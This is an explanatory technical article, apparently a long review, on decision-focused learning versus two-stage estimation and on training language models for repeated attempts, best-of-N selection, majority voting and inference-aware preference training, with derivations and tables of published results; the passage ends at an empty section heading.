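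The model predicts a cost of $x - \theta$ and has to learn $\theta$, whose true value is 0. Its decision switches at $x = \theta$. If it learns $\theta = 0.2$, it gets the decision wrong for $x$ between 0 and 0.2, which is 10% of cases. Each mistake costs $2x$, or 0.2 on average, so the regret is 0.02. In general,

$$\text{regret}(\theta) = \int_0^{|\theta|} 2x\cdot\tfrac12\,dx = \frac{\theta^2}{2}.$$

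Two-stage training estimates $\theta$ by least squares, which here means averaging $X_i - Y_i$ over the data. Each of these differences is the true $\theta$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, so the average has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Putting that into the formula gives an expected regret of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and 100 observations, this is 0.005.

End-to-end training instead picks the $\theta$ whose decisions have the lowest average cost on the data. Its regret has no simple formula, so Hu and colleagues simulated 500 datasets at each of several sizes from 32 to 2,048. On log-log axes, regret fell with dataset size along a line of slope −1.02 for two-stage training and −0.669 for end-to-end training, close to the predicted −1 and −2/3. Over that range, the fitted lines imply that regret falls about 70-fold for two-stage training and 16-fold for end-to-end training.

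End-to-end training uses only a small part of the data when it compares two thresholds. The thresholds 0 and 0.2 lead to different decisions only for observations between them, about ten out of 100. The true difference in average cost is 0.02, but with $\sigma = 1$ the noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of about 0.063, so end-to-end training can't reliably reject 0.2. Least squares uses all 100 observations, because a cost observed at $x = 0.9$ is as informative about $\theta$ as one observed at $x = 0.1$. Its estimate of $\theta$ has a standard deviation of 0.1.

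The same reasoning gives the exponent. For a threshold $\theta$, the true difference is $\theta^2/2$ and the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\theta/n}$. The two are equal when $\theta$ is proportional to $n^{-1/3}$, and squaring that gives regret proportional to $n^{-2/3}$.

The difference remains even without noise ($\sigma = 0$). Least squares then recovers $\theta$ exactly from a single observation, but end-to-end training still can't distinguish two thresholds between the same neighbouring observations, because they lead to the same decisions on the training data. Mo Liu's tutorial describes turning costs into decisions as a filter that removes much of the information in the data. Losing that information slows learning in a well-specified class but helps in a misspecified one.

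### When the model is wrong

A small change to the example makes the filter useful. Suppose the average cost is still $x$ for negative $x$, but $3x$ for positive $x$. The best decisions are the same as before, but no model of the form $x - \theta$ now fits the costs. Least squares raises its predictions to fit the higher costs on the right, and with unlimited data it settles on $\theta = -0.5$. It then makes the wrong decision for every $x$ between −0.5 and 0, which leaves a regret of 0.125 that more data can't remove. End-to-end training ignores the size of the costs far from the threshold, and its regret goes to zero as the data grows.

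A more flexible model reduces the regret. If least squares can also fit the slope, the threshold moves to −0.25 and the regret falls to about 0.03. If the line can bend at zero, the model class is well-specified again and two-stage training regains its advantage.

Hu and colleagues compared two-stage training with end-to-end training, represented by SPO+, on a 5×5 grid of roads whose expected costs were a degree-5 polynomial of five features. Two-stage training had lower regret with a linear model on all the correct polynomial terms, but SPO+ had lower regret with a linear model on the five raw features, though it was still high in absolute terms. With a kernel model, which is flexible enough to approximate the true costs closely without matching them exactly, two-stage training did nearly as well as with the correct model, and SPO+ did worse.

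When the simple model is wrong, a more flexible model may be a better remedy than a different loss. Hu and colleagues also point out that SPO+ is guaranteed to reach the best decisions only when the model class is well specified, which is where they expect two-stage training to do better anyway. The evidence for SPO+ under misspecification is therefore mainly experimental.

Training for accuracy doesn't always work better when the model is flexible, though. Liu and Grigas trained linear models and small neural networks to choose portfolios of 50 assets, with a constraint that kept the portfolios diverse. When the true costs were a polynomial of degree 1 or 2, the losses they compared performed about equally well. At higher degrees, training on regret or SPO+ beat training for accuracy, even with the neural networks. A network that can represent the true costs may still predict them poorly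 after training on limited data.

*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) makes a narrower comparison, between two models that were both trained with a decision-focused loss. In a transportation problem, both models supplied predictions to a robust optimizer, which allows for costs that are worse than predicted. One was trained with ordinary SPO+ and the other with a version of SPO+ that included the robust optimizer. They did about equally well on a smaller problem where the true costs were linear, as the models assumed. The model trained with the robust optimizer had a clearer advantage on larger problems and when the true costs were nonlinear, although its predictions were less accurate.

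### Smooth problems

The results so far concern linear objectives, where the optimizer needs only the average cost. With a nonlinear objective, it usually needs the whole distribution. Suppose a shop has to choose its stock before it knows the day's demand, and an unmet order costs nine times as much as an unsold item. The shop should stock the 90th percentile of demand, so that it runs out on 10% of days.

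Suppose demand follows a normal curve with a known standard deviation of 20 items and an unknown mean. Two-stage training estimates the mean from past demand and adds 25.6 items to reach the 90th percentile. End-to-end training adjusts the mean until the resulting stock would have cost least on past days, which means stocking the 90th percentile of recorded demand. With 100 days of data, the stock level has a standard error of 2 items under two-stage training and about 3.4 under end-to-end training. Regret grows with the square of the error, so average regret is about 2.9 times as high under end-to-end training. End-to-end training has the larger error because it discards information: the percentile depends on how many days had demand above the stock level, but not on how far above it demand was.

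*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for smooth nonlinear problems. Its two-stage method fits a distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. In a well-specified class, regret shrinks like $1/n$ both for this method and for training for the decision, so only the constants differ. For large samples, regret is roughly quadratic in the parameter errors, and no standard estimator has a smaller asymptotic variance than maximum likelihood, so the two-stage method's constant is no larger.

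Two-stage training is then better across the whole distribution of regret. Its regret is no more likely than that of end-to-end training to exceed any given threshold. This is a stronger result than a lower average, because a method with a lower average could still produce very large regret more often. Elmachtoub and colleagues also consider *sample average approximation*, which skips the model and picks the decision with the lowest average cost on past data. It does worst of the three in a well-specified class and best in a misspecified one, where two-stage training does worst. They also extend the comparison of two-stage and end-to-end training to problems with constraints and to decisions that depend on features.

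How much harm a misspecified model does depends on the decision. Suppose the shop's demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, so that most days are quiet and a few are very busy. The shop fits a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation. To run out on 10% of days, it should stock 230 items. The normal curve gives 228, so the error is nearly harmless. To run out on only 1% of days, it should stock 461, but the normal curve gives 333, and the shop would run out on about 3.6% of days.

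### How wrong is too wrong?

The 2023 result implies that, with unlimited data, even a tiny amount of misspecification can reverse the ranking of the methods. Every real model is slightly misspecified, but real datasets are finite. So in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) compare the size of the misspecification with the sampling noise, which is about $1/\sqrt n$.

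| Misspecification relative to noise | Two-stage | End-to-end | Sample average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much smaller | lowest regret | middle | highest regret |
| About equal | most bias, least variance | middle on both | least bias, most variance |
| Much larger | highest regret | middle | lowest regret |

In the middle row, any of the three can have the lowest regret, depending on the problem. More data reduces sampling noise but not a fixed flaw in the model. A developer who collects more data without changing the model therefore moves down the table, towards the conditions that favour end-to-end training. Making the model more flexible can move the problem back up.

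*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) splits regret into a part that remains with unlimited data, a part that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and a part that shrinks like $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size. End-to-end training never has a larger remaining part than training for accuracy, and its $1/\sqrt n$ part is zero. The paper calls this a "universal double benefit".

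The modified one-dimensional example shows where the second benefit comes from. Two-stage training settles on a threshold of −0.5, where regret changes quickly. Sampling noise that moves the threshold to −0.6 raises regret from 0.125 to 0.18. End-to-end training settles at 0, where regret is at its minimum, and the same-sized shift to −0.1 adds only 0.005.

Two-stage training can still have an advantage in the $1/n$ part of the regret. If the model is nearly well-specified, this advantage is small but makes very large regrets rarer than under end-to-end training. If the model is clearly misspecified and there is enough data, the double benefit of end-to-end training outweighs this advantage. In the modified example, regret would eventually be above 0.06 in almost every two-stage run and below 0.06 in almost every end-to-end run.

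### Language models

None of these theorems covers language models, so applying their lessons to language models is an inference. They assume a fixed set of independent examples, but in reinforcement learning a language model generates its own training data. Most of them also need a linear or smooth objective, and a tree search or an agent scaffold is not a linear program. Finally, they assume a single downstream problem, which leaves out objectives that change over time and users whose goals are unknown.

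A selector that picks from a list matches this setting most closely. Hu and colleagues note that any choice among a finite number of options becomes a linear problem if the model predicts a cost for each one. A reward model in best-of-N similarly scores each of the N answers. If the reward model could represent the true scores, the results on near-ties suggest training it for accurate scores rather than for the quality of its picks. The base policy differs because it supplies the options.

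A base policy's equivalent of a well-specified class would contain a model that almost always gives the best answer to every prompt. That model would do equally well with one attempt, ten attempts or a vote, so ordinary and inference-aware training would have the same target. The targets conflict when the model falls short of this standard, as in the choice between a model that always solves half of the problems and one that solves each problem one time in five.

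Large language models are very flexible, which should bring them closer to the well-specified case. But they still fail on hard problems, and the experiments with kernels and neural networks show that flexibility alone doesn't determine which kind of training works better. In alignment training, the KL penalty may also keep a network from reaching the best policy even when the network could represent it. In that respect, alignment training resembles the misspecified case at any model size.

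The amount of data probably matters too. When a program can check the answers, a developer can collect as many scored attempts as the computing budget allows. Noise should then be small compared with the model's flaws, which favours inference-aware training. Human preference labels are expensive and inconsistent, so noise is more likely to dominate, and the simpler target may be safer. Inference-aware targets can also discard information, as end-to-end training does. For example, pass@k gives a group of answers the same score whether one or several are correct.

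If the analogy holds, inference-aware training should help most on hard problems with a reliable checker and plenty of samples. It should help least where the model already succeeds almost every time or where feedback is scarce. Experiments can test this by training the same language model both ways and comparing the two versions when each gets repeated attempts or when a vote among its sampled answers decides the final one.

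## How are language models trained for repeated attempts and voting?

To train a language model for repeated attempts, developers mostly reweight its training problems. Problems that the model rarely solves count for more, and problems that it often solves count for almost nothing. The weights come from the gradient of pass@k, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ for a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt:

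$$\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

The factor $\nabla p$ is the gradient that ordinary pass@1 training follows. Training for pass@k keeps its direction on each problem and multiplies its size by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For $k = 16$ the weights are:

| Success rate per attempt | 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success within 16 attempts | 15% | 56% | 95% | 99.998% |
| Weight | 13.8 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 0.0005 |

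The weight at a 5% success rate is about 15,000 times the weight at 50%. Raising the success rate from 5% to 6% increases pass@16 by about 7 points, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds less than a thousandth of a point. Once the model solves a problem half the time, that problem has almost no effect on training unless the success rate drops again.

As with the delivery routes, the two targets conflict only because one model has to handle many problems. On any single problem, a higher $p$ raises pass@k for every $k$.

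A large weight doesn't help with problems that the model never solves. Reinforcement learning needs correct answers to reinforce, and at a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 samples contains a correct answer only about 1.6% of the time. Multiplying the weight by the success rate $p$ gives $kp(1-p)^{k-1}$, the chance that exactly one of $k$ attempts is correct. This chance is largest when $p = 1/k$, which is a success rate of about 6% for 16 attempts. Tang and colleagues likewise expect the training signal to be densest at success rates on the order of $1/k$.

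### When fine-tuning makes retries less useful

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can make a model worse at repeated attempts while its single answers improve. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's open model Llama-3-8B to answer MATH problems without written reasoning. They used the standard loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct answer.

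| Passes through the training data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

With thousands of tries at short answers, some of these successes are probably lucky guesses. But the decline is already large at 16 attempts, and Chen and colleagues traced it to overconfidence. As training went on, the model put increasing probability on its top answer to each test problem, and only a small portion of its most confident answers were correct. When the top answer was wrong, further samples mostly repeated it. Easy training problems contributed most to this. Late in the first pass through the training data, steps on the easiest of the five difficulty levels were already lowering pass@256.

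Their remedy, *direct coverage optimization*, replaces the loss with the negative logarithm of pass@k:

$$-\log\big(1-(1-p)^k\big).$$

Its gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

$$\frac{kp(1-p)^{k-1}}{1-(1-p)^k}.$$

Because of the logarithm, this weight never exceeds 1. For $k = 16$ it is 0.66 at $p = 5\%$ and 0.0002 at $p = 50\%$, so hard examples keep most of their ordinary weight and easy ones lose nearly all of it. For $k = 256$ it is already down to 0.03 at $p = 2\%$. Many examples in a batch then contribute almost nothing, so Chen and colleagues replace them with new ones.

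Models trained this way were much less confident, and pass@k was highest when the $k$ in the loss was close to the number of attempts in the test. The gain was smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning. Many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so $p$ has no simple formula in that case and the researchers estimated it by sampling. After five passes through the data, a loss designed for 64 attempts gave a higher pass@64 than the ordinary loss (64.3% compared with 60.9%) but a lower pass@1 (7.8% compared with 9.9%).

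Ousherovitch and Tewari used the same loss in their Mistral-7B experiment on MATH, again with answers only, and also tried smaller numbers of attempts. They first gave all their models two passes of ordinary training. Standard errors are between 1.5 and 2.2 points.

| Trained for | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 | pass@32 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt (ordinary) | 15.8% | 29.6% | 37.9% | 46.3% | 53.7% | 59.8% |
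| 4 attempts | 15.2% | 30.5% | 39.9% | 49.2% | 57.5% | 63.8% |
| 16 attempts | 14.5% | 30.1% | 40.3% | 50.9% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| 64 attempts | 13.5% | 28.5% | 38.7% | 49.4% | 59.3% | 67.6% |

Pass@1 falls because the loss stops rewarding high confidence in any one answer. The model trained for 16 attempts gets most of the pass@64 gain of the model trained for 64, and its pass@1 falls about half as much. A developer who is unsure how many attempts the deployed system will allow might therefore train for a moderate number, though the differences between neighbouring rows are within the noise.

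Formal proofs need a different version of the loss because a proof has several steps and each must be valid. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to propose steps, which the proof assistant Lean checks. When they applied the loss to the probability of whole proofs, the share of problems solved within about 4,000 attempts rose only from 37.4% to 38.7% on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems.

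They then applied the weight to each step separately. This discourages the model from giving any single step a probability much above a chosen level, such as one in eight, so it explores roughly eight options at each point. A four-step proof then has a chance of about $1/8^4$ per attempt, or 1 in 4,096, and 4,000 attempts find it roughly 60% of the time. With 32 options per step, the chance per attempt falls to about one in a million and 4,000 attempts would almost always fail, but a short proof with an unusual step becomes easier to find.

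No single width helped much, but the pooled attempts of five models with different widths solved 43.6% of MiniF2F, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary model with the same total number of attempts. On theorems from Lean's mathematics library, the pooled models solved 62.2% and the ordinary model solved 57.0%.

### Training for best-of-N

Chow and colleagues, whose work appeared in December 2024 and then at the ICLR conference in 2025, developed both supervised and reinforcement-learning methods for best-of-N with a learned verifier. Because picking the highest-scored answer (the *argmax*) has no useful derivative, they replace the exact best-of-N distribution with a smooth approximation:

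$$\pi_{\text{bon}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda_N Q(x,y)}.$$

Here $Q(x,y)$ is the share of the base policy's answers that $y$ matches or beats on the verifier's score, and $\lambda_N$ is a constant that grows roughly in proportion to $N$. If $\lambda_N$ is 10, an answer that beats 95% of the others gains about 90 times as much weight as one that beats half. Researchers call this form *variational* because it is the best fit within a family of simpler distributions.

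The supervised method maximizes the probability of expert answers under $\pi_{\text{bon}}$. The logarithm of that probability contains the ordinary target, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, plus $\lambda_N Q(x,y)$, which rewards the model when the expert answer outscores the model's typical answers. In the gradient, the normalization term subtracts the gradient of these two terms averaged over the model's own best-of-N outputs. The updates therefore cancel out when those outputs resemble the expert data.

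The reinforcement-learning method samples N answers, has the verifier pick one, and scores that answer with the true reward. If the reward is above average, the update makes the picked answer more likely and answers that the verifier would have ranked above it less likely. If the reward is below average, the update does the opposite. The model thus learns to produce sets of answers from which this particular verifier picks a good one.

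When the verifier is perfect and answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-N is the same as pass@N and the approximation is unnecessary. Let $f = 1-p$ be the failure rate. One version of the method learns from correct and incorrect outputs of best-of-N, with weights

$$g^+ = \frac{N f^{N-1}}{1-f^N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad g^- = \frac{N f}{1-f}.$$

Both weights grow as the problem gets harder. Another version trains only on correct outputs, with the weight $N f^{N-1}(1-f)/(1-f^N)$. This is the same weight as in direct coverage optimization, written in terms of the failure probability $f$, although the two groups derived it separately.

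The gains that Chow and colleagues report for Gemma 2B came from different versions of the training. Training with the learned verifier raised best-of-32 accuracy on MATH from 26.8% to 30.8%. Training with the true reward raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%. The first version barely improved pass@32, and the second improved best-of-32 much less than the first did. For best-of-N, it was important to train with the verifier that the deployed system would use.

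The verifier-trained model also improved on single answers, from about 22% to 26%, so training for many attempts doesn't always lower pass@1. Chow and colleagues suggest that sampling 32 answers per problem during training exposed the model to better solutions than it would otherwise have found.

For programming, they trained on one set of short Python exercises and tested on another, HumanEval. The version that learns only from correct answers raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, a gain of about nine of HumanEval's 164 problems, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%. The 9B model showed similar trends.

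Ousherovitch and Tewari use a simpler, rank-based weight for best-of-N. Each answer gets a weight of $Nu^{N-1}$, where $u$ is the share of the model's answers with a lower reward. This is the pass@k weight with $u$ in place of $1-p$. With $N=16$, an answer better than 95% of the others gets a weight of 7.4, and a median answer gets 0.0005.

They tested it on ProtGPT2, a model that generates protein sequences, with artificial rewards. In one task, the reward had a mediocre peak that was easy to reach and a better one beyond a region of low reward. Ordinary training settled on the mediocre peak, with an average reward of 3.2 for a single sample, while training for best-of-8 reached 9.8. In a second task, where each protein had to balance the properties of another, ordinary training was better for single samples (7.3 against 5.7), but training for best-of-8 was better when the system could choose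 among 32 (9.9 against 8.9).

### Training for a vote

A majority vote requires different weights. Very hard problems should get little weight, because a rare correct answer loses the vote, and so should problems where the correct answer already wins easily. Ousherovitch and Tewari derive weights for all three procedures from one rule, which they call *Compute Aligned Training*. In reinforcement learning, the weight is the slope of the final success probability with respect to $p$. In supervised training, where the loss is a logarithm, the weight is that slope times $p$, divided by the final success probability.

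| Procedure | Weight in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| pass@N | $N(1-p)^{N-1}$ |
| Majority vote, $m$ votes needed | $N\binom{N-1}{m-1}p^{m-1}(1-p)^{N-m}$ |
| Best-of-N | $Nu^{N-1}$ |

Suppose the correct answer needs 6 of 16 votes to win. The voting weight is then largest near $p = 1/3$, where the vote could go either way:

| Success rate per attempt | 5% | 15% | 35% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
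| Weight for 16 checked attempts | 7.4 | 1.4 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | about 0 |
| Weight for a vote among 16 | 0.009 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.002 |

The pass@N weight is exact, but the voting weight requires two simplifications. First, the distribution of wrong answers can't be observed in supervised training, so the researchers tune $m$ as a setting. In reinforcement learning, which already samples many answers, they estimate $m$ from the most common wrong answer. Second, they ignore how changes in the wrong answers' probabilities affect the vote, a *diagonal approximation* that avoids extra sampling. On 81 MATH problems with eight votes, this approximation overestimated the slope by about 24% on average, assuming that wrong answers lose probability in proportion to their current probabilities. A similar check for best-of-N on proteins found an overestimate of 26%. Errors of this size mostly change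 how far each update moves the model, which a lower learning rate can offset.

The voting gains were small. For these experiments Mistral-7B learned from worked solutions, and the standard errors are between 1.8 and 2.0 points.

| Trained for | 1 sample | Vote of 4 | Vote of 8 | Vote of 16 | Vote of 32 | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.9% | 22.9% | 23.3% | 23.6% | 23.8% | 23.9% |
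| Vote of 8 | 22.2% | 23.7% | 24.8% | 25.4% | 25.6% | 25.7% |
| Vote of 16 | 22.4% | 24.3% | 25.2% | 25.9% | 26.1% | 26.2% |
| Vote of 64 | 21.4% | 22.7% | 23.7% | 24.2% | 24.5% | 24.9% |

Each model beats ordinary training at the number of votes it was designed for, but by 2.3 points at most, so no single comparison is conclusive. The model trained for 16 votes is better than the one trained for 64, even in a vote of 64. One likely reason is that training for more votes is noisier. In supervised training, the voting weight on very hard examples approaches $m$, so a few of them can dominate an update. The threshold may also have been a better guess for 16 votes.

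A small follow-up experiment supports the idea that wrong answers matter. Ousherovitch and Tewari added a term that makes the correct next word more probable than rivals sampled from the model. Voting over 64 answers then gave 18.2% accuracy, compared with 17.6% for the voting weight and 16.2% for ordinary training, although single answers were slightly less accurate.

With reinforcement learning, a model trained for votes among 4 attempts reached 23.0% in a vote among 16, compared with 20.9% for a model trained for votes among 8 and 19.2% for ordinary training. When voting with the number of attempts they were trained for, the first two models were only about half a percentage point better than ordinary training.

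### Estimating the gradient from a group of answers

In reinforcement learning, a developer doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate the gradient from a group of sampled answers. Tang and colleagues credit each answer with the group's result minus the result without that answer. This credit is as sparse for voting as for pass@k. With voting, it is nonzero only when the winning answer leads by one vote, since otherwise removing one answer doesn't change the result.

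The estimate is correct on average but noisy, so Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the group's average credit from every answer. This reduces the noise but biases the estimate, because it now targets the average result of the group with one answer missing. For pass@8, that is pass@7, so the bias is usually harmless.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) reduces the noise by sampling more answers than the target requires. It samples $n$ answers and averages the credit over every subset of $k$. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, two of them correct, and the target is pass@4. Under the method of Tang and colleagues, neither correct answer gets credit in a single group of 16, because the other one makes it redundant. But in a random subset of four that includes a given correct answer, there is an 80% chance that the other three are all wrong, and the correct answer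 gets credit in proportion to that chance. A simple formula gives the average over all 1,820 subsets without listing them.

The simplest form of Walder and Karkhanis's estimator also gives some credit to wrong answers that share a subset with a correct one. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) criticizes this but confirms that the estimator follows the pass@k gradient on average. In their language-model experiments, Walder and Karkhanis subtract the score each subset would have had without the answer being credited, which removes the credit for wrong answers.

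They compared targets on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 16 answers per problem. The table compares ordinary training, their method with $k = 8$, and the method of Tang and colleagues with $k = 16$. They used an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model and test | pass@1, ordinary | pass@1, k = 8 | pass@16, ordinary | pass@16, k = 8 | pass@16, Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
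| Gemma, MATH | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, MATH | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% | 58.6% |
| Gemma, HumanEval | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% | 66.4% |
| Llama, HumanEval | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% | 75.5% |
| Gemma, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% | 18.0% |

On mathematics and code, training for eight attempts raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4. Standard errors over three training runs were 1 point or less, which makes this the clearest evidence of the trade-off. The results also show that reducing noise in training can matter more than matching the number of attempts used in the test. The method of Tang and colleagues optimized pass@16 but scored lower on it than a less noisy method that optimized pass@8.

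On the puzzles, the pass@k target also helped Gemma find new solutions during training by keeping its answers varied. Ordinary training stalled because the model rarely found a solution to learn from. Over the whole of training, Gemma solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once with the ordinary target and 84% with the pass@k target at $k=8$. Even pass@1 rose sharply with the pass@k target. Adding a general bonus for randomness helped far less.

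Walder and Karkhanis also avoided the loss of pass@1 by changing the target during training, from $k = 8$ for the first 1,500 steps to $k = 1$ afterwards. The final model matched an ordinarily trained model on pass@1 and was better at every larger number of attempts they measured.

Ousherovitch and Tewari replaced the pass@N weight with the supervised weight to reduce noise. The pass@N weight for a very hard problem is close to $N$, so its contribution to the variance grows like $N^2$. The supervised weight stays below 1, but it shrinks the updates on the hardest problems by up to a factor of $N$. In their tests with Mistral-7B on MATH, training for 16 attempts gave a pass@32 of 40.0%, compared with 35.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

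### Scores instead of right and wrong

Many rewards are scores, such as the share of tests a program passes. The equivalent of pass@k is then *max@K*, the expected highest score among $K$ answers. The subset method extends to max@K, and Walder and Karkhanis used the share of tests passed as the reward in their programming runs.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., 2026) identifies a remaining source of noise in that method. The method credits an answer with its average improvement over the best of $K-1$ others. This credit can be zero but never negative, so every update makes some of the sampled answers more likely and none directly less likely. This adds noise because which answers become more likely depends partly on which ones the model happened to sample.

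A *centred* estimate avoids this by making the credits in each group add up to zero. For each answer, Takashiro and colleagues recompute the other answers' credits as if it had never been sampled, then subtract the average of those credits from its own. They call this average a *leave-two-out* baseline, since each term leaves out both the answer receiving the credit and the one being compared. Subtracting the average of the other answers' original credits would bias the gradient, because each answer affects the credits of those that compete with it.

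The result has a simple meaning. It is the average best score in groups of $K$ that include the answer, minus the average best score in groups of $K$ that exclude it. For four answers and $K=2$:

| Score of the answer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit without centring | 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Centred credit | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.07 | 0.33 |

Without centring, training reinforces the answer that scored 0.5 even though a pair usually does better without it. Both estimates are correct on average, but the centred one varies less. Two methods that other groups published in 2025 use the same credit up to scaling. So does the biased variant from Tang and colleagues, if treated as a method for $K$ equal to the group size minus one.

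By the end of training, centring had cut an indirect measure of gradient variance by 77.4% on Llama-3.2-3B. It also improved average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks by 2.4% for this model and by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with the uncentred method. These runs used $K=2$, far below the 256 attempts in the test. Ordinary reinforcement learning remained competitive when the test allowed very few attempts. The runs also used automatically checked mathematics answers, so the evidence for graded scores comes from the theory and from small simulated problems.

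### Larger models

Tang and colleagues ran the largest reinforcement-learning tests, on Llama 3.1 70B. They trained the model on competitive programming problems to maximize pass@8 and tested it with up to 100 attempts. The table gives results on the CodeContests test set for two training algorithms, plain policy gradient and the more elaborate and widely used PPO.

| Algorithm and target | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
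|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, ordinary | 26.2% | 35.1% | 39.8% |
| Policy gradient, pass@8 | 20.6% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| Policy gradient, pass@8, biased | 19.3% | 39.5% | 51.9% |
| PPO, ordinary | 24.9% | 34.6% | 41.1% |
| PPO, pass@8 | 21.2% | 41.4% | 51.0% |
| PPO, pass@8, biased | 22.6% | 45.1% | 56.3% |

The advantage at 100 attempts is 10 to 15 points. Part of it comes from ordinary training making the model worse at repeated attempts, as its pass@8 fell during training. The gains carried over to a second programming benchmark, where pass@100 on hard problems rose from about 11% to between 18% and 22%, with almost no loss of pass@1.

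On MATH, the 70B model did not clearly benefit. It already solved about 90% of the training problems within four attempts, so nearly all groups contained several correct answers and gave no training signal. The benefit reappeared on a harder set of mathematics problems, though Tang and colleagues measured it only on the problems they trained on. For the 8B model, pass@4 training did better than ordinary training on the MATH training problems, but ordinary training also did well on pass@4 for the test problems.

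The gain in pass@k is well established for open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, because several groups have found it in mathematics and code using different methods. At 70 billion, the evidence comes from the programming results and from Chen and colleagues, who found the same overconfidence and a similar benefit from their loss in Llama-3-70B. The evidence for best-of-N with a learned verifier comes from Chow and colleagues' Gemma models, and the evidence for voting is weaker still. None of these experiments used a current frontier model. Such a model would solve most of these benchmark problems on the first attempt, and the pass@k weight is close to zero for problems solved that easily, so any gain would have to come from much harder ones.

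## How does preference training change when a reward model picks the answer?

If a reward model will pick the best of several answers, preference training should focus more on making excellent answers likely and less on avoiding poor ones, since the reward model will discard those. Avoiding bad answers becomes more important than producing excellent ones if a user will retry until something harmful comes out. InfAlign, a framework by Balashankar and colleagues, handles both cases by changing the reward.

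With the KL penalty written out, standard preference training from a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The solution multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

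With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that scores one point higher than another becomes about 7.4 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was before training. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started.

### The win rate after selection

Reward models learn from comparisons, and comparisons establish which answer is better but not by how much. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, therefore judge a trained model by its win rate against the starting model rather than by its average score. InfAlign keeps that measure but applies it after the procedure $T$ has run. With $W^{T}$ for this win rate, the training target is

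$$\max_{\pi}\; W^{T}(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The penalty still compares the two models before the procedure runs. Balashankar and colleagues chose this because the model also has to do other jobs, often without the procedure. If the penalty compared the procedure's outputs instead, a change of variables would reduce the problem to ordinary preference training.

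In symbols, their theorem that a suitable transformed reward $\mathcal{R}$ exists for every procedure is

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{R}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})\big\} = \arg\max_{\pi}\big\{W^{T}(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})\big\}.$$

To prove this, let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the procedure and set $\mathcal{R} = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Putting this reward into the formula for the ordinary solution gives $\pi^*$.

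That is no help in practice, because it requires knowing $\pi^*$ in advance. A second result describes the transformed reward more usefully:

$$\mathcal{R}(x,y) = \frac{\partial\, W^{T}(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{ref}})}{\partial\, \pi(y \mid x)}\bigg|_{\pi = \pi^*}.$$

An answer's reward is a derivative: the amount by which the final win rate would rise if that answer became slightly more likely. The derivative has to be taken at the optimal policy $\pi^*$, which in turn depends on the reward. A developer could alternate between updating the policy and updating the reward, but each reward update would need a sum over every text the model could write, and Balashankar and colleagues have no guarantee that the process would reach the optimum.

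### From scores to ranks

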